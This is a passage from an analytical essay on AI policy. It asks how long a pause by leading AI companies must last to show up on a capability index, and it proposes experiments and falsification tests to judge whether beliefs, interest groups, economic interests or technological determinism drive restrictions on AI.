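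Researchers could measure the decision more directly by comparing the dates on which companies had planned, before 22 March, to start training their next models with the dates on which they started. Chip-purchasing plans and investor documents might contain the planned dates. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could record such dates in future, along with the reasons for any change.

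### How long a pause must last to show up

Since September 2024 the most capable models have been reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since then. Thirteen reasoning models set records between September 2024 and June 2026, and their scores typically lie within about 1.2 points of a straight line.

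Between records the best score stays flat while the line keeps rising, so the best score regularly falls behind the line even when nobody pauses. The largest such gap was about 4.4 points, just before OpenAI released o1 in December 2024. A pause has to create a larger gap before anyone can distinguish it from an ordinary wait for the next model. If the best score is on the line when the slowdown begins, the time this takes in months is

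12 × 4.4 / points lost per year.

| Slowdown across all leading companies | Points lost per year | Time until the gap exceeds 4.4 points |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stops | 14 | About 4 months |
| Progress slows by half | 7 | About 7.5 months |
| Progress slows by a quarter | 3.5 | About 15 months |

These are minimum times. The best score has sometimes been about 1.6 points above the line, and a complete stop that began then would take about five months to show. A pause in training also doesn't affect the index until the missing models would have come out, possibly months later. The 4.4-point gap is the largest of only twelve, so a longer ordinary wait is likely to occur eventually.

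The pauses of 2026 were far too short to detect in this way. If every leading company had copied Anthropic's six-week delay, the index would have lost about 1.6 points. A pause by one company may not affect the best score, because another company can set the next record. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

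Technical changes can hide a pause or look like one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models brought a sudden jump in scores and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A six-month pause just before such a jump would have been almost invisible. The acceleration appeared on three of the four measures it examined, which all rely heavily on mathematics and programming. More frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is, so Epoch AI checked its results by drawing a line between successive records and comparing the values for each day. A search for a pause would need the same check on several measures.

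### Observations on which the accounts disagree

Researchers could make each of these observations within a few years. The last column covers the determinist view that economics and physics determine the path of technology.

| Observation | If ideas act directly | If ideas need groups | If interests decide and ideas are cover | If technology follows its own course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials hear briefings on AI risk at different times, chosen by lot | Briefed officials restrict AI more, even where no group is active | They do so only where a group is active or takes up the issue | They talk more about risk but decide as before | Rules may change, but the best models improve at the same pace |
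| Companies have similar beliefs but different revenue | They are about equally cautious | Those under pressure from staff, funders or campaigners are more cautious | Those with most to lose from a delay are least cautious | Rivals soon replace whatever a cautious company holds back |
| A leader with different beliefs takes over | The company or agency soon changes what it does | It changes only if the groups around it change their positions | It carries on as before | It may change, but the industry's pace does not |
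| A country has no AI industry | Restrictions depend on what officials believe | They depend on whether an organised group asks for them | They appear where someone gains from them, such as workers or publishers | They make no difference to the best models |
| The public loses interest in a pause | The pause lasts until somebody deals with the danger | It lasts while an organised group presses for it | It ends when the lawsuits and bad publicity do | It ends when a rival catches up |

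Briefing some officials and not others would apply the method of the studies of judges and mayors to a dangerous technology. Suppose 10 per cent of officials would restrict some use of AI in a given year without a briefing, and 20 per cent would do so after one. A researcher would need about 200 officials in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

A more ambitious experiment would also randomly choose where a campaign group lobbies. It would fill in all four cells of the table about the orchard drone and show whether a briefing and a campaign have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Detecting an extra effect of 10 points would take about 1,600 officials, which is possible because the United States has more than 7,000 state legislators. However, legislators talk to one another, so those without a briefing might still hear the argument.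 There are too few heads of leading AI companies to run an experiment of this size on them.

Comparing companies is easier, but the results are harder to interpret. A company with more revenue loses more from a delay, but it may also have a longer lead and more cash, which make a delay easier to survive. Ideally, a researcher would compare companies equally far ahead of their nearest rivals, or one company before and after its revenue grows. The researcher would also need evidence of beliefs not yet influenced by revenue, such as what the founders wrote before they had anything to sell.

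A change of leader separates the effect of beliefs from that of interests only if the new leader was not chosen for her beliefs. Directors who want faster growth may appoint someone who worries less about risk, and her beliefs will then seem to cause a change that the directors had already decided on. Changes caused by illness or accidents avoid this problem. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) compared economic growth before and after national leaders died in office of natural causes or in accidents, and found that these deaths affected growth, mainly in autocracies. Such deaths will be rare among AI executives, but a minister who resigns for family reasons, or an official who changes departments on a fixed schedule, could provide a similar comparison.

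In countries without an AI industry, researchers can observe whether officials restrict AI when no domestic producer objects. Economic interests can still affect policy there, since foreign companies lobby abroad and a government may hope to attract data centres. These countries also give up less by restricting AI, so a law there is weaker evidence of conviction than the same law in California. It would be useful to compare two countries with similar economies and no AI companies, only one of which has an active campaign against AI.

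For pauses, the researcher should decide in advance how to measure attention. She might say it has faded when newspapers mention the incident less than a tenth as often as in the first week. If a company keeps its restrictions for a year after that, bad publicity is a poor explanation. But restrictions can also last because nobody has bothered to remove them, so she should check whether they still disadvantage the company and whether its managers have reconsidered them.

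### What would count against each account

The claim that ideas act directly would be hard to defend if officials and executives usually did nothing even when they sincerely believed AI was dangerous, had the authority to act and faced no organised opposition. It would also be weakened if records made public later repeatedly showed that staff, investors or a government had demanded slowdowns that had seemed independent. One such discovery would remove one piece of evidence, but a long series would suggest that researchers had been overlooking the influence of interest groups.

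A single well-documented restriction would refute the claim that ideas always need the support of interest groups, provided that no group had asked for it and nobody expected one to. The 2022 American ban on selling advanced chips to China may be an example, although the officials behind it feared China's military more than AI itself. The more cautious claim, that ideas usually need this support when an industry objects, would be refuted only if such restrictions were common and survived the industry's attempts to remove them.

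The strongest evidence against the view that interests decide would be a company giving up a large and certain profit right after its leaders changed their minds about the danger, while its competitors, investors and the laws it faced stayed the same. Defenders of this view could always reply that the leaders wanted a good reputation or an easy conscience. A fair test would therefore require them to list the company's interests before it decides, and to accept the result if the list predicts the wrong decision.

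The determinist view allows for delays, so a detectable pause would not be enough to refute it. The pace of progress after the pause would matter more. Suppose all the leading companies stopped for a year, and the best models returned to the old trend line within a few months of restarting because chips and ideas had accumulated. The pause would then have delayed progress temporarily without changing how advanced the technology was a year later. If the best models were still a year behind the trend line five years later, people would have changed when the technology arrived. To show that people had changed which technology arrived, a researcher would need to find something nobody built, even though companies could have built and sold it at a profit and their rivals could not have stopped them from building it.
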